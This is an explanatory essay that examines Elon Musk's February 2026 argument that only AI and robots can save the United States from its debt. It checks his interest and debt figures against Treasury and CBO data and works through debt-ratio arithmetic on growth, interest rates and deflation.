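# Musk's argument that only AI and robots can save the United States from its debt

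## What Musk argued in the February 2026 interview

In February 2026 the businessman Elon Musk argued that only economic growth can now save the United States from bankruptcy, and that only artificial intelligence (AI) and robots can bring enough of it. The federal government has borrowed to cover a deficit every year since 2002, and over that period its debt has grown much faster than the economy. The usual remedies are higher taxes, lower spending and faster growth, which brings in more revenue and makes a given debt easier to carry.

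Musk is the chief executive of the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and his AI company, xAI, develops the Grok models. He made the argument in an interview published on 5 February 2026. The interviewers were Dwarkesh Patel, whose podcast covers AI, science and history, and John Collison, cofounder and president of the payments company Stripe, who also released the conversation on his own show, Cheeky Pint. Patel published the transcript under the title *Elon Musk*. The interview lasts more than two and a half hours and is mostly about data centers in orbit, humanoid robots and the running of SpaceX. Musk discusses the debt for a minute or two near the end.

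The argument came up because of DOGE, the Department of Government Efficiency. President Trump created DOGE by executive order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, to cut federal spending and modernize the government's computer systems. Despite its name, it was a temporary organization, with small teams inside the federal agencies. It canceled contracts and pushed through mass layoffs. Musk led it in practice, although the White House described him as a senior adviser to the president. He gave up this work and left Washington at the end of May 2025, eight months before the interview. DOGE closed on schedule on 4 July 2026.

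### The exchange on the debt

Patel began with Musk's forecast that AI and Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, would produce double-digit growth rates "within a matter of years". Musk said he thought that was right. He had made a bolder forecast six weeks earlier, in a post on X of 24 December 2025 that ForkLog reproduced. There he expected double-digit growth "within 12 to 18 months", and thought triple-digit growth was possible in about five years if "applied intelligence" is a fair proxy for economic growth. The US economy has typically grown by 2 or 3 percent a year in recent decades.

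Patel asked what the point of the DOGE cuts was if the economy was going to grow so much. The cuts do seem odd given that forecast. An economy growing at 10 percent a year doubles in a little over seven years, and most savings from trimming the federal payroll would look small by comparison.

Musk first answered that "waste and fraud are not good things to have", which would justify cuts however fast the economy grew. He then said that without AI and robotics the country is "totally screwed", because the debt is "piling up like crazy" and the interest, at over a trillion dollars a year, exceeds the military budget. He had hoped to use some of his time to "slow down the bankruptcy of the United States" and give AI and robots long enough to "help solve the national debt".

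Musk immediately took back the word “help”, saying that AI and robots are “the only thing that could solve the national debt” and that without them the country is “1000% going to go bankrupt”. Collison’s transcript has the same correction. The claim that AI would help, alongside taxes, spending restraint and ordinary growth, hardly needs defending. The correction commits Musk to the view that every other remedy would fail, so a single workable package of tax and spending changes would prove him wrong.

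Musk did not give a total for the debt in this exchange. The $38.5 trillion figure reported with his argument comes from press coverage, including Fortune's 7 February article, which also reported his "over a trillion" in interest as about $1 trillion.

### The argument as six premises

Musk was speaking off the cuff, and some of what his conclusion needs he left unsaid. Written out in full, the argument has six premises:

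1. The debt and the interest on it are growing unsustainably.
2. Without AI and robots, this ends in bankruptcy.
3. Nothing else can solve the problem.
4. AI and robots will bring enough growth, soon enough.
5. That growth will repair the federal budget.
6. Spending cuts can delay the crisis until then.

Someone could accept that AI is necessary (premises 1 to 3) but doubt that it will be sufficient (premises 4 and 5), in which case the country is in trouble with or without it. Someone could also think that AI might well repair the budget but that a tax increase would have done so too.

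Under Musk's argument, DOGE's spending cuts save the country only if a crisis would otherwise arrive before AI has repaired the budget and the cuts delay it past that point. Musk didn't say when the crisis would come or how long the cuts would delay it. His post on X does imply that the growth would arrive between late December 2026 and late June 2027. Even if growth of that size took a few years to affect the budget, the delay would be decisive only if the crisis were close. The more confident one is in Musk's growth forecast, the weaker the case for DOGE, which is roughly the point of Patel's question.

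### Which premises Musk argued for

Musk supported his claim that the debt is growing unsustainably with one comparison, that interest payments exceed the military budget. This shows how large the burden is but little about how it will change. The comparison can also reverse for reasons unrelated to solvency. As Fortune pointed out, Trump's promise to raise annual defense spending to $1.5 trillion could make the military budget larger than interest again, and borrowing the money for that would increase the debt.

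Musk asserted, without giving an argument, that the United States will go bankrupt without AI and robots. He did not say what bankruptcy would mean for a national government or when to expect it. A few minutes later he complained that the federal government “just prints more money”, whereas the states must more or less stay within their budgets or go bankrupt. A government that can print the money it owes may have other serious problems, especially inflation, but it need not go bankrupt in the way a state or a company does.

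He also asserted, without argument, that nothing else can solve the debt. Tax increases never came up. Other parts of the interview offer a better case for this premise. Musk said of his time at DOGE that even very obvious waste had proved extremely difficult to cut. When discussing China, he said that the US birth rate has been below replacement since about 1971, and that a country which wants to build more refineries will “run out of humans” to staff them. If politics blocks spending cuts and the workforce barely grows, reducing the debt burden would depend mostly on higher output per worker, and AI is an obvious possible source of that. This is probably the strongest version of the premise, but it still leaves out taxes, and Musk raised the shortage of people to explain why America cannot match Chinese manufacturing, without mentioning the debt.

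The premise Musk argued for at length is that AI and robots will bring enormous growth. He expected this to happen in two stages. First, AI learns to do anything that a person with a computer can do. Musk said he would be surprised if this had not happened by the end of 2026. He said a company with such a system would have access to trillions of dollars of revenue, and suggested starting with customer service, an easy market that he put at about 1 percent of the world economy. Second, humanoid robots extend the same ability to physical work. Musk calls the Optimus robot “the infinite money glitch” because robots can build more robots. The name comes from programming errors that let video-game players collect unlimited money.

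Musk argued that a robot's usefulness is roughly the product of three things that each grow exponentially: digital intelligence, the capability of AI chips, and electromechanical dexterity. The product of the three grows faster than any one of them. If each improved by 30 percent a year, usefulness would rise by about 120 percent a year. But one weak factor limits the whole product. A highly intelligent robot with a poor hand is not much use in a factory, and Musk told his interviewers that the hand is a harder electromechanical problem than the rest of the robot combined.

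Collison objected that labor is only one factor of production, so even with unlimited robots the economy would run short of land, copper, or some other input. Musk conceded that the glitch was “not infinite” but thought the economy could still grow by many orders of magnitude. He estimated that an economy capturing a millionth of the Sun’s energy would be about 100,000 times the size of Earth’s today, give or take a factor of ten.

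That answer concerns how large the economy could eventually become, but the debt argument depends on how soon it grows. Musk's own remarks suggest this could take time. He said production of Optimus would start "agonizingly slow" because its parts are custom-made and have no existing supply chain. He guessed that the third version of the robot could do 10 to 20 percent, maybe more, of the work that people now do in a Tesla factory. He also expected that by the end of 2026 the world would be making more AI chips than it had the electricity to run. Patel pointed out that building a million robots takes the manufacturing capacity that the robots are meant to supply. Musk replied that one can close that loop "pretty quickly", starting from a small number of robots, but did not elaborate.

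Musk gave no argument for the premise that growth will repair the budget, perhaps because he thought it obvious that a vastly richer country can pay its debts. Growth improves a government's budget only to the extent that the government taxes the new income and does not spend the proceeds. Musk predicted in the same interview that companies made up entirely of AI and robots would vastly outperform companies with people in them. If he is right, much of the new income will be profits instead of wages, which the federal government taxes differently.

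Musk qualified the last premise, that cuts can buy time, with a "maybe". Any cut that does not cost the government revenue elsewhere reduces borrowing, so some delay is plausible, but Musk did not estimate how much in this exchange.

### Musk’s commercial interest

Musk's companies make the kinds of products he says could save the country. Tesla is developing Optimus for sale, and xAI sells AI models. SpaceX plans to put AI data centers into orbit, which Musk told Patel and Collison would be the cheapest place to run AI within 36 months. Fortune (2026) covered this prediction in a separate article. CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk's Nutso Comments on US National Debt & Robots* (2026) made the connection to his businesses scornfully: "Tesla's new product is what will save the country". Musk was aware that investors might be listening. When Collison asked about a possible stock-market listing for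 SpaceX, Musk declined to go into detail, saying, "You can't hype companies that might go public."

None of this makes the argument wrong, and Musk knows more about manufacturing robots than most people who write about the federal debt, but it is a reason to compare his timetables with what his companies have delivered. Tesla announced on 21 October 2026 that it had started producing Optimus in Fremont, California, on a line with a planned capacity of a million robots a year. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) noted that the company disclosed no output, orders or revenue for the robot. Musk told investors that deliveries to other companies would begin only around the end of 2027. He cited hands, durability and AI as obstacles, according to *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026). In early December, he estimated that Optimus would reach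 large-scale production around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla's Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says*.

If double-digit growth arrives by June 2027, as predicted in the post on X, it will come before any Optimus is at work outside Tesla. Tesla also has a lot at stake in the robot. Its profit in the third quarter of 2026 was 43 percent lower than a year earlier, while its spending on research and development was 69 percent higher, and 易 describes Optimus as an increasingly important part of the company's account of its future growth.

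### Budget terms

Testing Musk's premises requires some terms he did not use. *Gross federal debt*, the $38.5 trillion figure, is everything the US Treasury owes, including what it owes to other parts of the government, such as the Social Security trust funds. *Debt held by the public* counts only what the Treasury owes to investors, foreign governments and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The *debt ratio* is debt held by the public divided by gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what the economy produces in a year.

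*Gross interest* is all the interest on Treasury debt, while *net interest* leaves out what the government pays to itself and subtracts the interest it receives. Musk did not say which he meant by “over a trillion”. The *primary deficit* is federal spending other than interest, minus revenue. Adding net interest gives the full deficit, so a government with no primary deficit can still have to borrow to pay interest.

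*Real growth* is the rise in output, and *nominal growth* adds the change in prices. With real growth of 2 percent and inflation of 2 percent, nominal growth is about 4 percent. *Total factor productivity* (TFP) is the part of output not explained by the amount of labor and capital used. It rises when the economy gets more out of the same workers and machines. The *labor share* is the part of national income paid to workers, and the rest goes to the owners of capital.

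The *CBO baseline* is the Congressional Budget Office's projection of the federal budget if current law does not change. The CBO is the nonpartisan agency that prepares budget estimates for Congress, and its baseline is the usual starting point for estimating how a spending cut or a burst of growth would affect the debt.

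## Checking the debt and interest figures

In the exchange on the debt, Musk claimed that the interest is over a trillion dollars a year and that it exceeds the military budget. Anyone can check both claims against the accounts the Treasury publishes each month. The federal fiscal year ends on 30 September and is named after the calendar year in which it ends. When Musk spoke, fiscal 2025 was the last complete year, and fiscal 2026 was four months old.

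### Interest of over a trillion dollars

Whether Musk was right about the trillion depends on which measure of interest he meant. The Treasury Department's *Final Monthly Treasury Statement* (2025) puts gross interest for fiscal 2025 at $1,216 billion. About $188 billion of that went to the government's own trust funds, such as Social Security's. Excluding that leaves $1,028 billion, which CBO's *Monthly Budget Review* (2025) lists as "net interest on the public debt" and which had never before passed $1 trillion. Net interest in the usual sense, which also accounts for interest the government pays and receives on things other than Treasury securities, was $970 billion.

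In February 2026, Musk was right on gross interest and on CBO's monthly measure, but slightly too high on net interest, which is the fairest of the three for judging the burden. According to CBO's *Monthly Budget Review for January 2026* (2026), interest on the public debt was $25 billion higher from October to January than in the same months a year earlier. If net interest rose by the same amount, it was about $995 billion over the twelve months before the interview.

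The claim has since become true on every measure. *U.S. debt interest payments hit $3 billion a day and jumped 8%* (Ma, 2026) reported gross interest of $1.36 trillion and net interest of $1.05 trillion for fiscal 2026. CBO's monthly measure probably reached about $1.14 trillion, based on the 11 percent rise in CBO's October estimate reported in *Federal budget deficit hits $2T as national debt costs surge* (Revell, 2026).

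EconoTimes' *US federal debt reaches $40.46 trillion, Treasury figures show* (2026) gives a much lower figure of $800 billion in accrued interest for fiscal 2026, which would make Musk wrong by a wide margin. But the types of security listed in the article account for the whole $800 billion, and they do not include Treasury bills, the government's short-term debt.

### Interest and the military budget

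Musk was right on the second claim, because net interest was higher than the military budget under either common definition. "Military budget" can mean the Defense Department's military spending, which was $868 billion in fiscal 2025, or the wider budget category of national defense, which includes the Energy Department's work on nuclear weapons and came to $917 billion.

Net interest exceeded defense spending again in fiscal 2026. Congress's Joint Economic Committee, whose Republican staff tabulate the Treasury's data, gives $1,052 billion for net interest and $917 billion for defense. The defense figure covers only the Defense Department, whose spending had risen by almost 6 percent. It is easy to confuse with the previous year's total for national defense, a wider category, because the two amounts happen to match. If the wider category was again about $49 billion larger, it came to roughly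 $965 billion.

| Billions of dollars | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gross interest | 1,216 | 1,360 |
| Net interest on the public debt (CBO's monthly measure) | 1,028 | about 1,140 (estimate) |
| Net interest | 970 | 1,052 |
| National defense | 917 | about 965 (estimate) |
| Defense Department, military | 868 | 917 |
| Medicare, after premiums | 997 | 1,073 |
| Revenue | 5,235 | 5,403 |
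| Deficit | 1,775 | 1,992 |

In October 2026, the United States spent more on defense ($124 billion) than on net interest ($103 billion). But a single month is a poor guide. November 1 fell on a Sunday, and when that happens the Treasury sends out military pay and some other payments early, in this case in October. Over the twelve months to October, net interest was higher, at $1,064 billion compared with $945 billion for defense.

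According to the House Budget Committee (2026), CBO projects that interest will exceed defense spending every year through 2036, when it will be almost twice as large. The projections assume current law stays in place, so they leave out the $1.5 trillion defense budget Trump has promised.

### Interest and Medicare

In the final accounts for fiscal 2026, Medicare, the federal health program for older people, cost $1,073 billion, slightly more than net interest at $1,052 billion. Medicare also cost more than interest in fiscal 2025. Some sources nevertheless go further than Musk did and put interest above Medicare too. *U.S. Ran a $2 Trillion Deficit Last Year, We Estimate* (2026) did so using a preliminary interest figure of about $1.1 trillion. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a nonpartisan group that campaigns for smaller deficits, published it on 1 October, the day after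 the fiscal year ended.

Whether interest exceeds Medicare spending depends on how each is measured. The Medicare figures in the table are net of the premiums enrollees pay, which come to well over $100 billion a year. For fiscal 2025, CBO's interest figure of $1,028 billion was larger than the $992 billion it reported for Medicare after premiums, but smaller than Medicare spending with the premiums added back. Ordinary net interest was smaller than Medicare spending whether or not premiums are subtracted.

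Whether interest exceeds Medicare spending also depends on the time of year. The Joint Economic Committee's *June 2026 Fiscal Update* (2026) puts interest at $827 billion and Medicare at $780 billion for the first nine months of fiscal 2026. Interest was also ahead at that point a year earlier, and both times Medicare overtook it by the end of September, so a summer headline can be accurate for the year to date but wrong for the full year.

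### Which debt total to use

The $38.5 trillion figure in press coverage of Musk's argument is about right for gross debt. The House Budget Committee put gross debt at $38.6 trillion, or 123 percent of GDP, in February 2026. Debt held by the public was then just under $31 trillion, or about 100 percent of GDP, according to the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO's February 2026 Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026).

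The government owes the rest to itself. When the Social Security trust fund holds a Treasury bond, one part of the government has a debt and another has an asset of the same size. The two cancel in the government's consolidated accounts for fiscal 2025, posted by Congress's audit office (GAO, 2026), which show $30.3 trillion of federal debt and interest payable, close to the amount held by the public. Economists use debt held by the public for the debt ratio because only outside lenders can refuse to lend or demand a higher rate.

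The trust funds' bonds still matter for future borrowing because the Treasury has to borrow from the public as Social Security cashes them in to pay benefits. CBO's projections already include this borrowing, and they show the gap between gross debt and debt held by the public shrinking from about 23 percent of GDP to about 16 percent by 2036. Gross debt also doesn't include everything the government owes. The same accounts show total liabilities of $47.8 trillion, including $15.5 trillion in benefits due to federal employees and veterans.

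Gross debt has grown by about $2 trillion since the interview. It reached $40.05 trillion on 18 August 2026, more than double its 2017 level, according to CBS News' *National debt tops $40 trillion after doubling in less than a decade* (2026). EconoTimes, citing Treasury figures, reported a total of $40.46 trillion on 23 October, with $32.61 trillion held by the public and $7.85 trillion held within the government.

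The debt ratio, however, hardly moved in fiscal 2026. CBO put it at 99.8 percent at the end of fiscal 2025, and the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget estimated 100 percent a year later. The ratio held steady because GDP in dollars grew about 6 percent, nearly as fast as the debt. By Ma's figures, about 2 points of that growth were real and the rest was inflation. Musk's phrase "piling up like crazy" fits the dollar total better than the ratio, at least for that year.

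### The CBO baseline of February 2026

The projections are better evidence for Musk's first premise. In its February 2026 baseline, CBO (2026) projects that the debt ratio will rise from 101 percent in 2026 to 120 percent in 2036. It would pass the record of 106 percent, set just after the Second World War, by 2030. In CBO's longer projection, the ratio reaches 175 percent in 2056.

The deficit grows from 5.8 percent of GDP in 2026 to 6.7 percent in 2036, but the primary deficit, which excludes interest, shrinks from 2.6 percent to 2.1 percent. Interest accounts for more than the whole increase. Net interest roughly doubles, from $1.0 trillion to $2.1 trillion. The House Budget Committee calculates that 66 cents of every dollar borrowed over the decade will go to interest. On these numbers, the debt problem gets worse even though the rest of the budget improves a little, which is close to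 what Musk was worried about.

Interest also takes up a record share of revenue. *$40 trillion U.S. national debt just got uglier as interest payments rise* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites an analysis by the investment firm DoubleLine, which put net interest at 18.5 percent of revenue in 2025, just above the 1991 record of 18.4 percent. The article equates this share with $1.25 trillion, but 18.5 percent of that year's revenue is $970 billion, which is the figure for net interest. The share rose to 19.5 percent in fiscal 2026.

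In 1991 the debt ratio was about 44 percent and the government paid about 8 percent on 30-year bonds. The ratio is now more than twice as high, and the government spends a similar share of its revenue on interest even though rates are much lower. A rise in rates would therefore cost the government more today than it would have then.

The baseline follows current law with one exception. CBO expects the Social Security retirement trust fund to run out in 2032. The law would then cut benefits by an average of 28 percent, but CBO assumes in its baseline that the government keeps paying them in full. Limiting benefits to the program's revenue would make the debt $3.4 trillion lower in 2036. Congress could also push the debt above the baseline by extending tax cuts that are due to expire. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget estimated in February that the debt ratio would reach 131 percent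 in 2036 if Congress did this and revived enhanced health insurance subsidies, and if the Supreme Court struck down many of Trump's tariffs.

### What has changed since February

The Supreme Court has since ordered the government to refund tariffs. CBO had counted on higher tariffs to reduce deficits by $3.0 trillion over ten years. Customs revenue instead fell from $195 billion in fiscal 2025 to $173 billion in fiscal 2026, and the deficit was about $140 billion above the baseline. Spending was slightly lower than CBO had projected, so the excess came entirely from lower-than-expected revenue, including weak corporate tax receipts.

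Interest rates have moved further from the baseline. CBO expected the yield on 10-year Treasury notes, the rate at which the government can borrow for ten years, to average 4.1 percent in 2026 and never to exceed 4.4 percent through 2036. By mid-October the yield was above 5 percent. Ma attributes the rise to Trump's war with Iran, which pushed up oil prices and bond yields.

The economist Ed Yardeni, whom Rogelberg quotes, blames AI for the rise in Treasury yields. Large technology companies issued $225 billion of bonds in the first half of 2026, and Yardeni argues that Treasury yields had to rise to compete for the same investors' money. This would be awkward for Musk, because the AI build-out would be adding to the government's interest bill before producing much of the growth he expects. Rogelberg doesn't estimate how much of the rise is due to AI, and a war and high inflation in the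 same year would make AI's effect hard to isolate.

Higher yields affect the budget gradually, because the government pays the new rate only on new borrowing. The average rate on its debt in fiscal 2026 was 3.53 percent. But about a third of the debt held by the public, more than $10 trillion, matures within twelve months, and the Treasury will have to borrow that money again. Each extra percentage point on $10 trillion costs $100 billion a year, about a tenth of the current net interest bill.

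The 5 percent yield does not apply to all of that debt, because much of it consists of Treasury bills, which already pay close to current short-term rates and which the Treasury can replace with more bills. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has been borrowing more at short maturities and has at least doubled the Treasury's buybacks of long-term bonds, to $4 billion or more per operation. These steps avoid committing the government to 5 percent for decades, but they expose more of the debt to changes in short-term rates.

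According to Ma, the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget estimates that if yields stayed about one percentage point above CBO's forecast, annual interest would reach $2.8 trillion, or 5.9 percent of GDP, "by the end of the decade". The figures fit 2036, the end of CBO's ten-year projection, and not 2030. CBO's projections imply a GDP of about $47 trillion in 2036, and $2.8 trillion is about 6 percent of that. In 2030, when the economy will be much smaller, the same sum would be well over 7 percent.

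On that reading, the higher yields would add about $700 billion to the $2.1 trillion in interest that CBO projects for 2036. Annual interest would then rise by about $1.75 trillion from its fiscal 2026 level, instead of by about $1.05 trillion.

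## How much growth would stop the debt rising

Musk spoke of "solving" the national debt, which could mean paying it off, lowering the debt ratio or holding the ratio steady. These goals require very different amounts of growth.

### What it would mean to solve the debt

Growth can't pay off the debt by itself, because a government repays debt only out of a surplus. Even if the United States ran a surplus of $1 trillion a year, instead of its latest deficit of almost $2 trillion, it would take more than thirty years to pay off the $32.6 trillion of debt held by the public. Governments seldom need to pay off their debt, since they can replace maturing bonds with new ones as long as investors will buy them.

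Lowering the ratio of debt to GDP is easier than reducing the debt itself, because the debt can keep growing in dollars as long as GDP grows faster. Holding the ratio steady is easier still, and a government can do it while running a deficit every year. If the ratio is 100 percent and GDP grows by 6 percent a year in dollars, the government can borrow almost 6 percent of GDP a year indefinitely without raising the ratio. The United States was roughly in this position in fiscal 2026.

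*Don't Count on Growth to Fix the Debt* (Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, 2026) estimates the real growth needed over the next decade to meet different goals. Holding the debt at 100 percent of GDP would take growth of 3.3 percent a year, compared with the 1.8 percent CBO projects. Growth of 4.4 percent would reduce the deficit to 3 percent of GDP by 2036, low enough for the debt to fall relative to GDP. Growth of 7.2 percent would balance the budget, which would stop the debt from growing in dollars but not reduce it.

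Musk did not say which goal he had in mind. Avoiding bankruptcy requires at most that the ratio stop rising, so that is the fairest test of his argument.

### The debt equation

Economists work out the path of the debt ratio with a short equation:

next year's ratio = this year's ratio × (1 + interest rate) / (1 + nominal growth) + primary deficit as a share of GDP

The interest rate is the average on all outstanding debt. Interest raises the ratio because the government borrows to pay it. Nominal growth lowers the ratio by increasing GDP, the denominator. The equation uses nominal growth because the debt and the incomes the government taxes are both in dollars. The primary deficit is what the government borrows for everything other than interest. The equation leaves out some minor borrowing that doesn't count toward the deficit, such as borrowing to make loans.

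This worked example uses debt of 100 percent of GDP, a primary deficit of 2.6 percent of GDP and an average interest rate of 3.4 percent. The figures come from CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026), and the interest rate is its net interest for fiscal 2026, $1,039 billion, divided by the starting debt of $30,172 billion. CBO's projections also imply that GDP will grow by about 3.9 percent a year through 2036 before adjusting for inflation, with real growth making up a little under half of that.

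At that growth rate, 100 × 1.034 / 1.039 is 99.5. Adding the primary deficit of 2.6 gives a ratio of 102.1 percent a year later. Repeating the calculation for ten years gives about 121 percent, close to CBO's 120 percent for 2036.

The ratio of debt to GDP would hold steady if nominal GDP grew about 6.2 percent a year. With inflation at 2 percent, that is real growth of about 4.1 percent, more than double CBO's projection but less than half the double-digit growth Musk expects. If nominal growth were 12 percent and nothing else changed, the ratio would fall to 94.9 percent in a year and to about 64 percent in ten.

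| Case | Nominal growth | Average interest rate | Ratio after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBO's projected growth | 3.9% | 3.4% | 102.1% |
| Real growth of 3%, inflation of 2% | 5.1% | 3.4% | 101.0% |
| Growth that holds the ratio steady | 6.2% | 3.4% | 100.0% |
| Double-digit growth | 12% | 3.4% | 94.9% |
| Double-digit growth, higher interest rates | 12% | 10% | 100.8% |
| Real growth of 10%, prices falling 8% | 1.2% | 3.4% | 104.8% |
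| The same, with interest rates at zero | 1.2% | 0% | 101.4% |

When debt is near 100 percent of GDP, the ratio changes each year by roughly the interest rate minus nominal growth, plus the primary deficit. In the first row, that is 3.4 − 3.9 + 2.6, or 2.1 points.

The example holds the primary deficit at 2.6 percent of GDP no matter how fast the economy grows. In practice, growth brings in more revenue, which is the main reason the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget estimates that 3.3 percent real growth would stop the debt rising, instead of 4.1 percent.

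If growth stayed at 12 percent forever, the ratio in this example would level off at about 34 percent. It would not fall to zero, because the government would keep adding 2.6 percent of GDP to the debt every year.

The equation also lets us compare growth with the remedies that Musk dismissed. With nominal growth at 3.9 percent, the government could hold the debt ratio steady by cutting the primary deficit from 2.6 percent of GDP to about 0.5 percent, or by roughly $700 billion a year. That would be hard, since the reforms to Social Security and Medicare and the new value-added tax listed in *Can We “Grow Our Way” Out of Debt?* (Steil and Schuster 2026) would together reduce the deficit by about $250 billion a year. Steil and Schuster suggest that even these measures would have little political support in Washington.

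### Interest rates and growth

The 12 percent case is too generous to Musk because it keeps the interest rate at 3.4 percent while the economy grows several times faster than usual. If the average rate rose to 10 percent, the debt ratio would rise to 100.8 percent despite the boom. The ratio would rise at any average rate above about 9.1 percent.

Interest rates tend to rise with growth for several reasons. A company that can earn 20 percent on a new robot factory will pay a high rate to borrow for it, and the Treasury has to compete for the same savings. People who expect to be much richer in a few years have less reason to save now, so lenders have less to offer. The Federal Reserve may also raise rates if spending runs ahead of what the economy can produce.

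CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects that interest rates will stay above their average of the past decade, partly because the debt is larger and productivity is rising faster. Ma (2026) reports in *CBO chief warns it's 'probably not plausible' that a strong economy alone* that CBO's director, Phillip Swagel, made the same point about growth at a Federal Reserve conference in October 2026.

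How far interest rates would rise in an AI boom is very uncertain. In the example, growth rises by 8.1 points, from CBO's projection to 12 percent. The debt ratio then falls only if the average interest rate rises by less than about 5.7 points, or 70 percent of the increase in growth. If rates rose as much as growth, the ratio would reach 102.2 percent after a year, about the same as with no boom. Textbook models of saving often imply that rates would rise at least that much. Actual interest rates have followed growth much more loosely, but the United States has no recent experience of sustained growth at the rate Musk predicts.

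If growth and interest rates both jumped, the debt ratio could still fall for a while, because the average rate on the government's debt rises only as old debt matures. Suppose growth jumps to 12 percent, the interest rate on new borrowing jumps to 10 percent, and a third of the remaining old debt matures each year. The ratio falls to about 97 percent after one year and 95 percent after three, then starts to climb again. The actual decline would probably last longer, because much of the debt that matures within a year is short-term bills, and the rest of the debt takes longer to come due.

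A boom could ease the debt burden for several years even if it eventually pushed interest rates up a lot. Musk could reasonably call that buying time. Congress would have to use those years to reduce the primary deficit, or the ratio of debt to GDP would start rising again.

Without a boom, the average interest rate on the debt will exceed nominal growth by 2031 under CBO's projections, according to Brookings, a Washington think tank. From then on, the ratio of debt to GDP would rise even if the government had no primary deficit. The Peter G. Peterson Foundation, which campaigns for lower deficits, reports that CBO expects the average rate to reach 4.2 percent by 2056.

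The debt itself also pushes rates up, though not by much. Ma reports Swagel's estimate that each extra point on the debt ratio adds 0.015 points to long-term rates, so the 20-point rise that CBO projects by 2036 would add 0.3 points. Ten years of 12 percent growth at unchanged rates would take about 36 points off the ratio. By the same estimate, that would lower long-term rates by about half a point, far too little to cancel the upward pressure from a boom.

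### Musk's deflation forecast

Deflation, a general fall in prices, would damage Musk's argument more than high interest rates would, and Musk himself has forecast it. In November 2025 he told Nikhil Kamath, an Indian investor and podcast host, that AI and robots were pretty much the only thing that could solve the debt crisis. He then said that they would probably cause "significant deflation", according to the transcript in The Singju Post (2025).

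Musk reasoned that prices depend on the ratio of money to goods and services, so they will fall if robots raise output faster than the money supply grows. He expected output growth to overtake money growth in "three years or less", which means by late 2028.

Musk did not say how fast prices would fall. If output grows by 10 percent and prices fall by 8 percent, GDP in dollars rises by only 1.2 percent (1.10 × 0.92 = 1.012). The debt ratio then rises to 104.8 percent, an increase more than twice as large as the one CBO projects. As Fortune (2026) noted in its report on Musk's argument, deflation raises the real burden of debt. The Treasury owes a fixed number of dollars, and each dollar buys more when prices fall.

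With real growth of 10 percent, the ratio of debt to GDP would still go down if prices fell by less than about 3.5 percent a year.

Kamath suggested that with deflation "interest rates go to zero" and the debt becomes a smaller problem, and Musk replied that this was most likely the case. *Elon Musk says only AI and robotics can solve the ‘insanely high’* (Pringle, 2025) attributes the remark to Musk, but the transcript shows that Kamath said it. Zero rates would help, but even if every Treasury security paid no interest from the first day, the ratio in this example would still rise to 101.4 percent. Investors would also earn a real return of almost 9 percent a year on these securities, because prices would be falling by 8 percent a year.

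Musk's formula has a deeper problem. If prices are money divided by output, then nominal GDP, which is prices multiplied by output, grows exactly as fast as the money supply. If money grows by 6 percent, nominal GDP grows by 6 percent whether output rises by 2 percent or by 10, and only the change in prices differs. On this theory, robots could greatly raise living standards without changing the growth term in the debt equation.

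The theory is too simple, because the same stock of money can support different amounts of spending. Many economists also expect a milder effect on prices than Musk does. Pringle found that commentators on AI mostly predict disinflation, in which prices rise more slowly, rather than a fall in prices.

A defender of Musk could reply that the Federal Reserve would not let prices fall by 8 percent. It aims for 2 percent inflation, and CBO expects inflation to return to roughly that rate in 2030. The Fed can lower interest rates and, once they reach zero, create money to buy bonds. If it kept inflation at 2 percent while output grew by 10 percent, nominal growth would be 12.2 percent. The ratio would fall to 94.8 percent after one year, 10 percentage points lower than in the deflation case with the same output.

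This is a good reply, but Musk can use it only if he gives up his forecast to Kamath that "you simply won't be able to increase the money supply as fast" as output. He gave no reason for that forecast, and his later proposals suggest he thinks the government can create a great deal of money. Miami Herald's *Elon Musk has a radical fix for an AI-dominated economy* quotes a post on X in which he said the Treasury should "send money directly to the people" because "we will desperately be fighting deflation". According to Il Foglio (2026), he told The Economist in July 2026 that the Treasury could issue checks without causing inflation as long as the money supply grew more slowly than output.

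Sending people checks would support nominal growth, but it would also widen the primary deficit if the Treasury borrowed the money. Steil and Schuster put the cost of President Trump's proposal to send every American adult $5,000 at $1.3 trillion, or about 4 percent of GDP. A payment of that size every year would raise the primary deficit in the example to 6.6 percent of GDP. With nominal growth of 12.2 percent and an unchanged interest rate, the debt ratio would still fall, to about 98.8 percent. An economy growing that fast could afford quite large payments, though perhaps not the "universal high income" Musk has in mind.

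Preventing deflation also brings back the problem of interest rates. Rates near zero are plausible when prices are falling, but much less so when output is growing by 10 percent and prices are rising by 2 percent. Musk's argument depends on having fast nominal growth and low interest rates together, but the deflation that would lower rates would also take away the nominal growth.

Musk's claim is most defensible in a narrower form, in which AI lets nominal growth rise without extra inflation. The Fed could produce nominal growth of 6 percent without AI by letting inflation run at about 4 percent, but lenders would soon demand higher rates to compensate. With AI, the Fed could allow the same nominal growth, or much more, while keeping inflation at 2 percent. This advantage would depend on the Fed as well as on AI.

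Musk also told The Economist that AI and robots would make money irrelevant by 2036 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*). If nobody needed dollars, a debt payable in them would not be much of a burden. But the Treasury has to refinance about $10 trillion in the next twelve months, and its lenders will expect to be able to spend what they get back.

### Bessent's claim that 3 percent is enough

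Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks far less growth would do. In September 2026, according to Ma, he told an audience at Southern Methodist University that growth of 3 percent would let the country grow its way out of the debt. Bessent meant real growth, so with inflation at 2 percent, nominal growth would be about 5.1 percent. That would cut the yearly increase in the ratio by about half, but the ratio in the example would still rise to 101.0 percent, and to just under 110 percent after ten years.

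Other estimates are more favorable to him. Steil and Schuster of the Council on Foreign Relations calculate that the ratio "roughly stabilizes" with 3 percent growth, although they call Bessent's complacency dangerous. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget puts the required growth at 3.3 percent, or 3.7 percent if Congress makes temporary policies permanent and certain tariffs disappear. Ma reports that the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, puts it at 3.5 to 4 percent over a decade.

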